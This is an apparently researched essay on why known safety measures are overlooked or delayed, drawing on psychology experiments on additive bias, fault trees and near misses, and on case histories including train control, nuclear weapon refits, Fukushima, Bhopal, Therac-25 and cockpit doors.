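Morris and colleagues analysed the answers of 185 participants. Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% were below it. For how well the dish suited the evening, 49% were above the midpoint and 33% were below it. General liking predicted whether a dish came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability for the evening did. The difference is large, although the lists relied on memory and may have left out dishes that participants dismissed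 immediately.

Thinking of the usual favourites first is often sensible. Morris and colleagues simulated someone with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time, who needs 1 unit to evaluate an action and 25 to carry one out. If this person evaluates *K* actions before each decision, the number of decisions they have time for is

$$\frac{1025}{K+25}.$$

Evaluating all 1,000 actions leaves time for only one decision, though an excellent one, while evaluating none leaves time for 41 habitual decisions. Evaluating between 2 and 12 actions was best when an action's general value was an imperfect guide to its value in the current situation.

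But the simulation rewards making many decisions quickly. Designing a chemical plant is different, because a delay of a few weeks matters much less than an explosion. Past success is also a worse guide when the technology is new. An engineer could easily think of the measures that worked on older machines and miss the one that the new machine needs.

#### Adding and removing

Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) also argue in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* that people search for additions by default and so miss improvements that involve taking something away. This could matter for safety, because removing a hazard can work better than adding a safeguard. At Bhopal, for example, the plant could have stored less of the chemical that leaked in 1984.

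Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* describes a task in which Adams and colleagues had 94 people make a pattern of squares symmetrical. Of these, 73 added squares, 18 removed squares, and 3 rearranged them. This may only show that people prefer adding, so the researchers ran eight experiments to find out whether people had thought of removing anything. People were more likely to spot a useful removal if the task prompted them to consider it or gave them several chances, and less likely if they had to do something else mentally demanding at the same time.

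In one experiment, researchers offered 197 people on a university campus a dollar to stabilise the roof of a Lego structure. A single block in one corner held the roof up, and the simplest solution was to remove the block and let the roof rest on the wide pillar below. Everyone read that each piece they added would cost 10 cents. Of the 98 people who read only this, 40 removed the block. The other 99 also read that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them removed it.

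This raised the share who removed the block from 41% to 61%, which suggests that many people hadn't thought of it. Some may instead have thought of it but been unsure whether the rules allowed it. The same ambiguity arises at work. An engineer who never proposes shutting down a storage tank may not have thought of it, or may assume that it isn't an engineer's decision.

Later studies suggest that the bias is real but depends heavily on the task. *People overlook subtractive change* (Fillon, Souchet and Girandola, 2022) repeated one of the original studies. FORRT lists this as a successful replication, in which participants came up with 1,155 ideas for additions and 297 for removals. But *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) found mixed results among 58 adults. There was no difference between adding and removing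 on the neutral versions of the symmetry task. Swedes were more likely than Americans to remove pieces, although the groups were too small to show much about either country.

The largest of these tests found a modest bias. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, gave symmetry and text-editing tasks to 588 people in one study and 751 in another, and 57% and 54% chose to add. In one experiment with the symmetry task, 66% added when adding and removing took the same number of steps, but only 29% did when removing took fewer. People can evidently think of removing something when that is clearly easier. The language model GPT-4o added in 96% of its answers. Newer models may behave differently, but anyone who asks a model for overlooked safety measures should probably ask specifically about things to remove.

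A laboratory task also leaves out the politics of removing things, since nobody loses a job or a contract when a student removes a Lego block. Hal Arkes, a decision researcher who did not work on the original study, told Science News that leaders make friends by adding people and money, while subtraction "has serious downsides". So when an organisation keeps a hazard it could have removed, somebody may well have thought of removing it and decided it wasn't worth the fight.

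### Gaps in a ready-made list

Giving people a list may not solve the problem, because they often don't notice what it leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees*, using a diagram of reasons a car might not start. Engineers use such diagrams in hazard analysis to trace the ways a system can fail. The full version had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause.

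People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. For this group, "all other problems" included everything on the missing branches, so by the first group's estimates it should have received 46.8%. They assigned it only 14.0%. Experienced mechanics also gave too little weight to what was missing.

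This may partly be misplaced trust, since a reader could reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. It is still a safety problem, because a manager who receives a professional-looking list of hazards will probably assume the same.

People also overrate lists they have written themselves. In the Oklahoma study of car faults, participants estimated the probability that each fault they had listed was the cause. When the researchers applied these estimates to everyone's pooled list, the total was 504% instead of 100%. Gettys reports that asking people to think of more possibilities reduced this overconfidence in a different task. This suggests a reviewer should ask what is missing from a list before asking how complete it is.

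### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but by luck did not, can discourage people from looking for better precautions when it should prompt them to. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked participants, including NASA staff, to judge a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks to save time. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw ruined it. In a third, the flaw caused a problem, but a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission.

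The manager made the same decisions in all three versions. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and less favourably after the failure. They seem to have counted the near miss as a success, although it revealed a dangerous flaw.

Dillon and Tinsley also asked people to decide whether a Mars rover should drive on through a possible storm or stop and wait. People who read that the rover had already come through storms undamaged were more willing to drive on. Since everyone had read the same odds of damage, the earlier luck was irrelevant, just as three heads in a row don't change the odds of the next toss of a fair coin. Real managers seldom know the odds, so they can learn something about them from past outcomes. They also have much more to lose than people deciding about an imaginary rover, which might make them more careful,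 or more reluctant to stop an expensive project.

The way people describe a near miss can change how others respond to it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined decisions about hazards such as hurricanes. People who read that earlier storms had done no harm were less inclined to protect themselves, but information about how close the harm had come counteracted this. Readers of an incident report may therefore be less likely to take precautions if it records only "no damage" than if it explains what nearly happened.

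In these experiments, the researchers told participants about the near miss. In an organisation, somebody has to notice and report it, and the people who know most about it may be those who would be blamed. If superiors judge managers as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did, a manager who skips the checks and gets lucky could be promoted to a bigger project.

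## Case histories of mitigations that were known but not adopted

US railways, the US military and the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were each told about a safety measure, or the hazard it guarded against, years before they acted. In experiments, by contrast, people often miss a good option because it never occurs to them. In most of these cases people knew of the measure, so we need to ask why they rejected or delayed it, and whether they were wrong to.

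### Automatic braking on US railways

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train if the driver fails to. It can prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, and accidents in which a train enters a work zone or runs through a switch left in the wrong position. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, began asking for a similar system after two commuter trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in August 1969. The collision killed four people and injured 43, according to NTSB (2019) testimony to Congress. The Belfer Center's *The result of 50 years of NTSB investigations and advocacy* dates the board's campaign to 1970.

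*Toll of railroads' speed control lag*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, reports that the board first recommended "automatic train control". This was technically feasible in 1970, because some US lines had used simple systems that stopped a train at a red signal since the 1920s. But the system that railways eventually installed relies on satellite positioning, which was not fully available until the 1990s. The often-quoted delay of 50 years is therefore fair for automatic braking in general, but too long for the satellite-based system.

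The Federal Railroad Administration could have required positive train control. It supported the technology for years, as it recounted in a 2012 rule, but held that the direct safety benefits could not justify an immediate mandate. Congress later asked for an updated analysis that included savings to railways and their customers, and the agency responded with *Benefits and Costs of Positive Train Control* (2004). The Mercatus Center's *Positive Train Control* quotes the agency as attributing the slow progress on freight lines to "prohibitive capital costs".

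On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train. The collision killed 25 people and injured about 102, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. The NTSB found that the engineer had been texting and that positive train control would have stopped the train in time. Thirty-four days after the collision, President George W. Bush signed a law requiring the system on many main lines.

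Congress could move this fast because both houses had already passed versions of a railway safety bill. The Chatsworth crash created a political opportunity to adopt a solution that advocates had prepared long before. James Hall, a former chairman of the board, told Trains magazine that it took a "tombstone mentality" to get Congress to act.

The original deadline was the end of 2015, but Congress extended it when the railways fell behind. They finished at the end of 2020, according to NTSB (2021). By then the board had investigated 154 accidents that it believed the system would have prevented. Those accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883.

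#### Were the railways right about the cost?

The government's own figures support the railways. According to BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, the regulator estimated that the system would cost $9.55 billion over 20 years and provide $440 million in safety benefits. A study for the railways' trade association found at most another $413 million in business benefits. The costs were therefore about 11 times the combined benefits.

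The safety board's count of deaths, about 6 a year, makes little difference here. The regulator's cost estimate is equivalent to about $900 million a year for 20 years at its 7% discount rate. If preventing deaths were the only benefit, each death prevented would cost about $150 million, while the US Department of Transportation was then valuing one at about $6 million. Preventing injuries and damage also has value, but the property damage in the board's cases came to less than $400 million over almost half a century.

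The Chlorine Institute, whose members make and ship chlorine, supported the system and commissioned a study which found that the regulator had understated the net benefits by more than $12 billion, according to Progressive Railroading's *Chlorine Institute to FRA* (2010). Much of the difference depends on savings to railways and their customers. If those savings were so large, we would expect the railways to have installed the system voluntarily, and the Mercatus Center makes a similar objection to the regulator's analysis. A partial answer is that railways run trains on each other's tracks, so they would have to coordinate to install compatible equipment.

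The other reply is that past deaths may understate the risk of a rare catastrophe. In 2005, a train ran through a misaligned switch in the small town of Graniteville, South Carolina, and released chlorine that killed people. A similar leak in a large city could have killed many more. This concern is reasonable, but closing a gap of this size would take a great many expected deaths.

A more selective programme looks much better. The large freight railways alone eventually spent $11.2 billion on the system, which covers about 57,500 miles in all, suggesting a cost of nearly $200,000 a mile. That is far more than the $23,000 a mile implied by an estimate that an LA Metro motion cited after Chatsworth and attributed to the safety board, of $2.3 billion for 100,000 miles of track. Even at the higher figure, equipping Metrolink's 186 miles in Los Angeles County would have cost about $37 million.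 Preventing 25 deaths would be worth $150 million at the government's valuation, so a one-in-four chance of preventing a collision like Chatsworth would have justified the cost.

Many other busy lines could have passed a similar test, though many quiet ones would not. The economist Jerry Ellig, who puts the mandate's cost at $12.5 billion, points out that the congressional hearings and committee reports on the 2008 law contain no analysis of alternatives. Congress seems to have done too little about the most dangerous lines at first, and then too much about all the others.

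### Safer designs for US nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon uses conventional explosives to compress its nuclear material. An accident can set off these explosives and scatter plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion. It could also, in principle, trigger the weapon's electrical firing system and cause a nuclear explosion.

US bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Neither crash caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but both caused significant radioactive contamination, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2011). In 1968, the government set a new standard requiring the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to be below one in a million per accident.

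By 1972, engineers at Sandia, the government laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, had worked out how to meet it. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) describes their design. A barrier isolates the parts that detonate the weapon from outside electricity, and power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes only after someone enters a specific code, and the other only when the weapon moves as it would in flight. If an accident has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating each switch, and the two are independent, the chance of defeating both is below

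$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The two switches might not be independent, because an intense fire could defeat both at once. The engineers therefore added a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the switches.

The laboratories also developed a less sensitive explosive to avoid scattering plutonium. Detonating it takes an impact at about 1,200 miles an hour, compared with about 100 for the conventional kind. But it has only two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it has to be heavier or less powerful.

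#### The campaign to fix older weapons

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and was alarmed. He insisted on the new electrical design for all new weapons and persuaded his superior, Glenn Fowler, to press for changes to the older weapons. On 15 November 1974, Fowler wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then produced the weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reproduces his letter.

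Fowler explained that engineers had designed most air-delivered weapons to spend long periods in storage, but the military had since begun keeping many of them on alert. In a fire, electricity might bypass the existing safety devices through charred plastic or melted solder. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing several others.

The main response was a joint study of the whole stockpile, approved in May 1975, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). The National Security Archive obtained this insider's history through a freedom-of-information request. William Stevens had led Sandia's nuclear safety department and was on Peurifoy's side. Some of Peurifoy's allies saw such studies as a delaying tactic, but Stevens praises the technical quality of this one. Sandia's staff kept campaigning and had briefed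 some 5,000 people by 1990.

New weapons began to include the safer electrical system in 1977 and the safer explosive in 1979. Progress on older weapons was much slower. The government started refitting one of the most worrying bombs, the B28, in 1984, but ran out of money for the work a year later. At the start of 1990, only 52% of the stockpile had the safer electrical system and 25% had the safer explosive.

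The military had several objections. Refitting the two most widely used Air Force bombs would have cost an estimated $360 million, and the Defense Nuclear Agency warned that refits would probably reduce the money for new weapons. Many officers also thought the existing weapons were safe enough and worried more about having them ready in a war.

Some officials also resented Sandia's involvement. Stevens describes an Army safety officer who openly opposed Sandia having any role in matters concerning weapons in military custody. Stevens also says the Joint Chiefs of Staff never gave Sandia the results of a study on improving the stockpile, although a Sandia employee had worked on it full-time.

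In September 1980, a bomber loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of another weapons laboratory, later told senators that the result could have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had blown the other way. Yet one of the weapons Fowler had warned about, a short-range missile called the SRAM-A, stayed on alert bombers for almost another decade.

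The decision finally came after Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn at Sandia in 1989. Glenn raised the problem with the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, who took it to the Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney. Newspapers reported the dangers in May 1990, and Cheney took the missile off alert bombers in June. That December, a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell told the House Armed Services Committee that there was no technical reason to delay fitting the safer electrical system to every weapon.

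Other things had changed besides publicity. The Cold War was ending, so keeping bombers ready to take off within minutes was less valuable. New three-dimensional computer simulations had also shown that, for some warheads, an accidental nuclear explosion was more likely than previously estimated. We can't tell from this case alone how much each change mattered.

#### The case for waiting

The military had already removed a major source of danger in 1968, when it stopped flying bombers on alert with nuclear weapons aboard. The Drell panel found that no accident had dispersed plutonium from a US weapon since then. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, the physicist Ray Kidder called the overall safety record "remarkably good" and noted that no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion.

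This record can't show that the weapons came anywhere near the standard of one in a million. The government has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, and many of them did not test the safety devices. Even if all 32 had, a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion in each accident would still result in no explosions about 5% of the time.

A better argument against refitting the old weapons is that they would soon be gone. Peurifoy himself wrote in a November 1977 letter, included in the Sandia National Laboratories report, that the government could avoid spending resources on less capable weapons if it modernised its forces quickly enough. If an accidental nuclear explosion would do $100 billion of damage, a $360 million refit is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of one by at least 0.36 percentage points over the weapons' remaining life. Nobody could estimate the risk that precisely,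 and a few years' delay in replacing a weapon could change whether the refit was worthwhile.

But this argument only explains why the military might refuse to refit old weapons, not why it kept them on alert. The 1977 plan that Peurifoy circulated already included taking some weapons off peacetime alert, an administrative change that required no new hardware. This would have slowed the response to an attack, which military leaders may have thought unacceptable during the Cold War. They would have needed to compare that delay with the risk of an accident, and Sandia's main complaint was that they did not take that risk seriously.

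In 1983, officials chose a conventional explosive over a safer one for the W88, the new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile, and their reasons were at least plausible. The safer explosive would have meant a modest reduction in each warhead's power, about 10% less range, or seven warheads per missile rather than eight. Officials judged that the safety benefit was small because the Navy handled its missiles in isolated places. In May 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was still defending the warhead as safe "when properly and safely deployed" (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

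The Drell panel was less confident because the warheads sit around a rocket motor that could detonate in a loading accident. It called for a review, but the Navy kept the conventional explosive. The panel also noted that crews could eliminate this danger by attaching the warheads after loading the missile into the submarine. Retirement solved the problem for most of the other weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* lists retirements among the main reasons that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved.

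### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site to around 14 or 15 metres above sea level. The ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level, and most of the generators and switchboards were in basements. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost at ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion.

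The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres, based on one that reached Japan from Chile in 1960. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised this to 5.7 metres in 2002 and made minor changes to the plant. That year, the government's earthquake research headquarters warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, which runs past Fukushima. It estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and about 6% for any particular stretch.

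TEPCO's engineers applied this warning to the plant in 2008 and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. Another calculation, based on a tsunami in 869 that left sand far inland, gave about 9 metres. The engineers estimated that a seawall would take about four years to build and cost tens of billions of yen, or hundreds of millions of dollars. In July 2008, a senior executive, Sakae Muto, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the method before TEPCO built anything. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

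Other plants were better prepared. Onagawa, which was closer to the earthquake, stood on ground almost 15 metres above sea level because its planners were worried about past tsunamis. The owner of the Tokai plant had recently raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local government published a higher tsunami estimate. The tsunami there reached about 5.4 metres, and two of the three emergency generators kept working. In France, the operator of the Blayais plant improved its flood defences after a storm flooded the site in 1999, and checked its other plants too.

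#### Was the accident preventable?

An investigation commissioned by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and its regulators should have foreseen and prevented it. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), by James Acton and Mark Hibbs, argues that the plant would probably have withstood the tsunami if TEPCO and its regulator had followed international best practice. In its reform plan later that year, TEPCO acknowledged a fear that adding safety measures would make people think the existing plant was unsafe and lead to lawsuits or a shutdown.

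A Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence in 2019, partly because it doubted that the 2002 warning was reliable enough to require a shutdown. Higher courts upheld the acquittals. A criminal conviction needs stronger proof than a finding that someone made a bad decision, so these verdicts don't settle whether TEPCO should have acted.

Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable for the Fukushima nuclear accident. The majority reasoned that a seawall designed for the 2008 tsunami estimate would probably not have stopped the real tsunami, which was much larger and came from a different direction. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the regulator should also have required watertight buildings.

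Timing also favours TEPCO, because a seawall that took four years to build would not have been ready by March 2011 even if Muto had approved it in July 2008. Only quicker measures, such as watertight doors or backup power on higher ground, could have helped by then, and they would have had to protect the whole electrical system. Two of the plant's generators survived the flood but were useless because their switchboards were under water. A third, at the sixth reactor, kept working, and the staff used it to save that reactor and the fifth.

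Spending a few years checking the estimate was not obviously unreasonable. Suppose the wall would have cost ¥50 billion and prevented a ¥21.5 trillion disaster. If the earthquake headquarters was right about the 6% risk, a three-year delay added a 0.6% chance of disaster, with an expected cost of about ¥129 billion. If the headquarters was wrong, waiting would have saved the ¥50 billion. Waiting was therefore better only if the chance that the headquarters was right was below about 28%. An executive who dismissed the warning as speculative could sincerely have put the chance lower than that, although nobody in 2008 knew what the disaster would cost or whether the wall would work.

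This doesn't justify doing nothing in the meantime. Watertight doors would have cost far less than a wall, so installing them made sense even for someone who thought the warning was probably wrong. TEPCO also had less reason to act than the country did, because much of the damage fell on others and the company could not have paid for it without government help. Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012, and its new rules required stronger tsunami defences and backup power from July 2013.

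### What stood in the way

Cost was the main obstacle for the railways, since everyone accepted that trains collide and that automatic braking would prevent some collisions. For the nuclear weapons, cost mattered mainly because refits competed with new weapons for money. At Fukushima, the seawall was expensive but the quicker measures were not, so cost can't fully explain why TEPCO did so little.

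Disbelief in the hazard mattered most at Fukushima, where TEPCO's executives doubted the earthquake estimate. It also slowed the weapons refits, because officers could point to decades without an accidental nuclear explosion. Such disbelief is difficult to overcome with a better or cheaper design. Sandia's engineers tried to persuade officials by testing components in fires and showing them the burned circuit boards, which seems to have worked better on other engineers than on the military.

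As far as these histories show, rivalry between organisations mattered only in the weapons case. Divided responsibility was a problem in all three. The safety board could recommend automatic braking but not require it. Sandia designed the weapons' safety devices, but the military had custody of the weapons. TEPCO referred its estimate to a professional society, while the regulator relied heavily on TEPCO for information. The Drell panel proposed creating teams that would challenge weapon designs and could take unresolved disputes directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. Such teams might have saved Peurifoy years of briefings, but they would have done little in the railway case, because the railways' objection was already well known in Washington.

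All three cases are famous partly because they involved accidents, so they are subject to selection on the outcome. They show that the people in charge can take a decade or more to act even after experts have described a danger and a remedy in writing. They can't show how often this happens, or whether divided responsibility makes it more likely. For example, we don't know how many other coastal plants have set aside equally alarming tsunami estimates without being flooded.

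The weapons case is less affected by this problem because the worst outcome, an accidental nuclear explosion, never happened. But for the same reason, nobody can be sure the refits would have prevented anything.

In each case, people argued about an expensive measure when a cheaper one could have removed much of the risk. The railways could have started with lines shared by passenger and freight trains, the Air Force could have taken its most worrying weapons off alert, and TEPCO could have made its electrical rooms watertight. People had already thought of at least some of these options. Congress had asked the railway regulator in 2003 to consider the savings from prioritised installation, and Sandia's 1977 plan included changes to alert status. An advocate whose main proposal is too expensive may do better by also offering a smaller one.

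## Case histories of mitigations that those in charge did not consider

Somebody had thought of at least part of a simple safety measure for the Bhopal chemical plant, the Therac-25 radiation machine and the cockpit doors of airliners before 11 September 2001, although these are often given as cases in which nobody had. In each case, the people in charge held a mistaken belief about the hazard that made the measure look pointless.

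### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. This set off a runaway reaction, and more than 40 tons of toxic gas escaped towards nearby housing. *Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987) puts the deaths at between 1,750 and 2,500 and the injuries at 50,000 or more. Later estimates of the deaths are higher.

The plant made MIC from other chemicals and then turned it into pesticide. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, storing the MIC was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used it as it was made, there would have been a few kilograms in a pipe instead of 100 tonnes in a tank.

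Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, had already proposed the general principle that plants should hold less hazardous material in a 1977 lecture, published in 1978 as *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. He was responding partly to a 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people. The leak there was large because only 6% of the raw material reacted on each pass through the plant, and the rest had to go round again. According to Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009), the official investigators and most commentators did not think of recommending that plants hold less hazardous material.

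Engineers now call this approach *inherently safer design*. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) lists four strategies: use a less hazardous substance, keep less of it, handle it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant. Designers should try these before they add alarms, sprinklers and procedures to control the remaining hazard.

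Added protections can fail together, as a nuclear weapon's two switches can in an intense fire. At Bhopal, according to the National Research Council, bad management weakened several layers of protection at once. A smaller stock of methyl isocyanate would have limited the harm even if the cause was sabotage, as Union Carbide has maintained.

#### Could the plant have managed without storage?

From 1961 to 1977, Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, made carbaryl, the main pesticide produced at Bhopal, without methyl isocyanate (MIC). The company switched to MIC in 1978 because the old process was corrosive, created a lot of waste and had a lower yield (86%, compared with 92%). The old process also used phosgene, another very toxic gas. The National Research Council thinks the switch may have reduced the overall risk at Institute, depending on how much harm the old process's pollution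 was doing. Union Carbide had therefore considered this alternative, and it had some good reasons to abandon it.

Making MIC and using it immediately was also workable, at least by 1985. DuPont had been buying MIC from Institute for a pesticide plant in Texas. When the Bhopal accident led to restrictions on transporting MIC, DuPont developed a process that produced it as a gas and fed it almost straight into the next reaction, so the system held only a few pounds at a time. The National Research Council cites work on this process from 1984 as well as 1985, so DuPont may have started before the accident. But Union Carbide designed the Bhopal unit in the 1970s, and it is unclear whether anyone could have built such a process at that scale by then.

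Storing less methyl isocyanate (MIC) at Bhopal would have required no new chemistry. Edward Munoz, a former senior manager at Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary, said in a sworn statement in 1985 that the subsidiary had wanted only token storage in small containers. He said the American parent company had insisted on large tanks like those at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. Union Carbide disputed this. A later legal complaint, published by EarthRights International, alleges that the company's chief executive took part in or approved the decision to store MIC in bulk.

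Statements made for a lawsuit after a disaster are weaker evidence than a memo from the time would be. If Munoz was right, those in charge considered the most practical mitigation at Bhopal but did not adopt it. If not, they probably never considered it, although Kletz had published the principle behind it two years before the MIC unit started up in 1980.

#### What the industry changed

After Bhopal, many companies drastically cut their stocks of MIC and other hazardous intermediates. Union Carbide first responded at its Institute plant by adding $5 million of safety equipment, much as people in the subtraction experiments add things by default. In 2008, the Institute plant still kept up to 200,000 pounds of MIC, more than twice the amount that escaped at Bhopal.

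By then the plant's owners had considered storing less. Demand for MIC varied with the farming season, and accidents are most likely when production stops and restarts. The MIC from DuPont's process was also less pure, which was a problem for another of the plant's pesticides. Between 1989 and 1991, the French company Rhône-Poulenc, which then owned the plant, studied giving each of four production lines its own MIC unit. It decided against this partly because an accident could then have happened in four places instead of one.

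In August 2008, an explosion near one of the plant's MIC tanks killed two workers. Bayer, the owner by then, announced that it would reduce the maximum stock by 80%, to 40,000 pounds. The National Research Council found no sign that Bayer had chosen this figure by comparing the danger of storage with the danger of more frequent restarts. In 2011, residents won a court order that stopped the plant from restarting MIC production, which Bayer then abandoned.

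### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a radiation machine that treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, and this beam was about 100 times stronger than the one used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each type of treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it could badly burn or kill the patient.

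The earlier Therac-20 had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented radiation overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and explicitly left out any that remained. The analysis included computer failures, but apparently only those caused by faulty hardware or random interference. AECL gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, without justification.

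The hospitals and AECL had installed eleven machines. Six patients received massive overdoses, compared with a typical dose of about 200 rads.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November |
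| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, probably lower | Needed surgery; survived with minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Paralysed; died of complications after five months |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to about 25,000 | Died of the overdose after three weeks |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

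The overdoses in Tyler happened when an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons within eight seconds. The software moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam set for X-rays. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked this out by practising with the operator until they could reproduce the error message.

A different error caused the 1987 overdose in Yakima. The software increased a counter by one each time it ran a setup routine, and checked the turntable only if the counter wasn't zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button during one of those passes.

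The Therac-20 had the same software error that caused the overdoses in Tyler. A physicist in Chicago noticed that the machine there blew fuses whenever a new class of students used it, and traced the problem to unusual ways of editing the settings. The interlocks had shut the machine down each time, so nobody was hurt. This comparison is stronger evidence than most accident histories because it includes machines on which the same fault did no harm.

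#### Did anyone consider an interlock?

AECL's engineers knew about hardware interlocks, since the company's earlier machines had them. But they seem not to have seriously considered that the software could have errors that made the interlocks necessary.

In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the position of the Therac-25's turntable. Canada's radiation regulator requested one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did the same in January 1986. AECL, the manufacturer, did not install one. It suspected a faulty switch, although it couldn't reproduce the fault, and announced that its improvements to the switches had made the system safer "by at least five orders of magnitude".

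Four more overdoses followed, but the device might not have prevented all of them. It would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose in Yakima, when the turntable was in the wrong position. In Tyler, the turntable was in the right position for electrons but the beam was wrong, so a device that checked only the turntable might not have detected the problem.

In February 1987, AECL announced several hardware changes, including the turntable device and a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. The circuit worked independently of the software, so it could protect patients from errors nobody had found yet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had concluded that software alone couldn't ensure the machine's safety. Some hospitals had reached a similar view earlier. Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

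Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* (2017) that engineers still often replace hardware protection with software in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants.

### Cockpit doors

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US airlines trained their crews to obey hijackers, land the plane and leave the rest to the authorities. According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), which investigated the attacks for the US government, this was a reasonable lesson from decades of hijackings. Hijackers usually wanted something they could negotiate for, such as asylum or the release of prisoners, and the longer a hijacking lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully.

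A stronger cockpit door adds little under a policy of complying with hijackers, because the pilots will open it. People proposed reinforced doors in early 2001. The head of the pilots' union security committee replied that he would open even a vault if hijackers had a noose around a flight attendant's neck. Reinforced doors had therefore not been adopted by 2001. They would have worked only with a different policy on when to open them.

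In August 1999, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, also considered the possibility that Osama bin Laden's followers might carry out a suicide hijacking. They judged it unlikely because the hijackers would have no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners.

The 9/11 Commission listed imagination as one of four kinds of failure, along with policy, capabilities and management. In *Foresight — and Hindsight*, a chapter of its report, the commission criticises the CIA's Counterterrorist Center for never analysing, from an attacker's point of view, how a hijacked aircraft could be used as a weapon, even though suicide attacks had by then become a principal tactic of terrorists in the Middle East. The commission wanted agencies to routinely work out how a surprise attack might happen, identify the warning signs, look for them, and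 prepare defences.

The FAA's analysts had imagined the attack and dismissed it, so "imagination" is a slightly misleading name for the problem. But a team told to plan a suicide hijacking would at least have had to ask what could stop it, and a cockpit door that stayed shut is an obvious answer.

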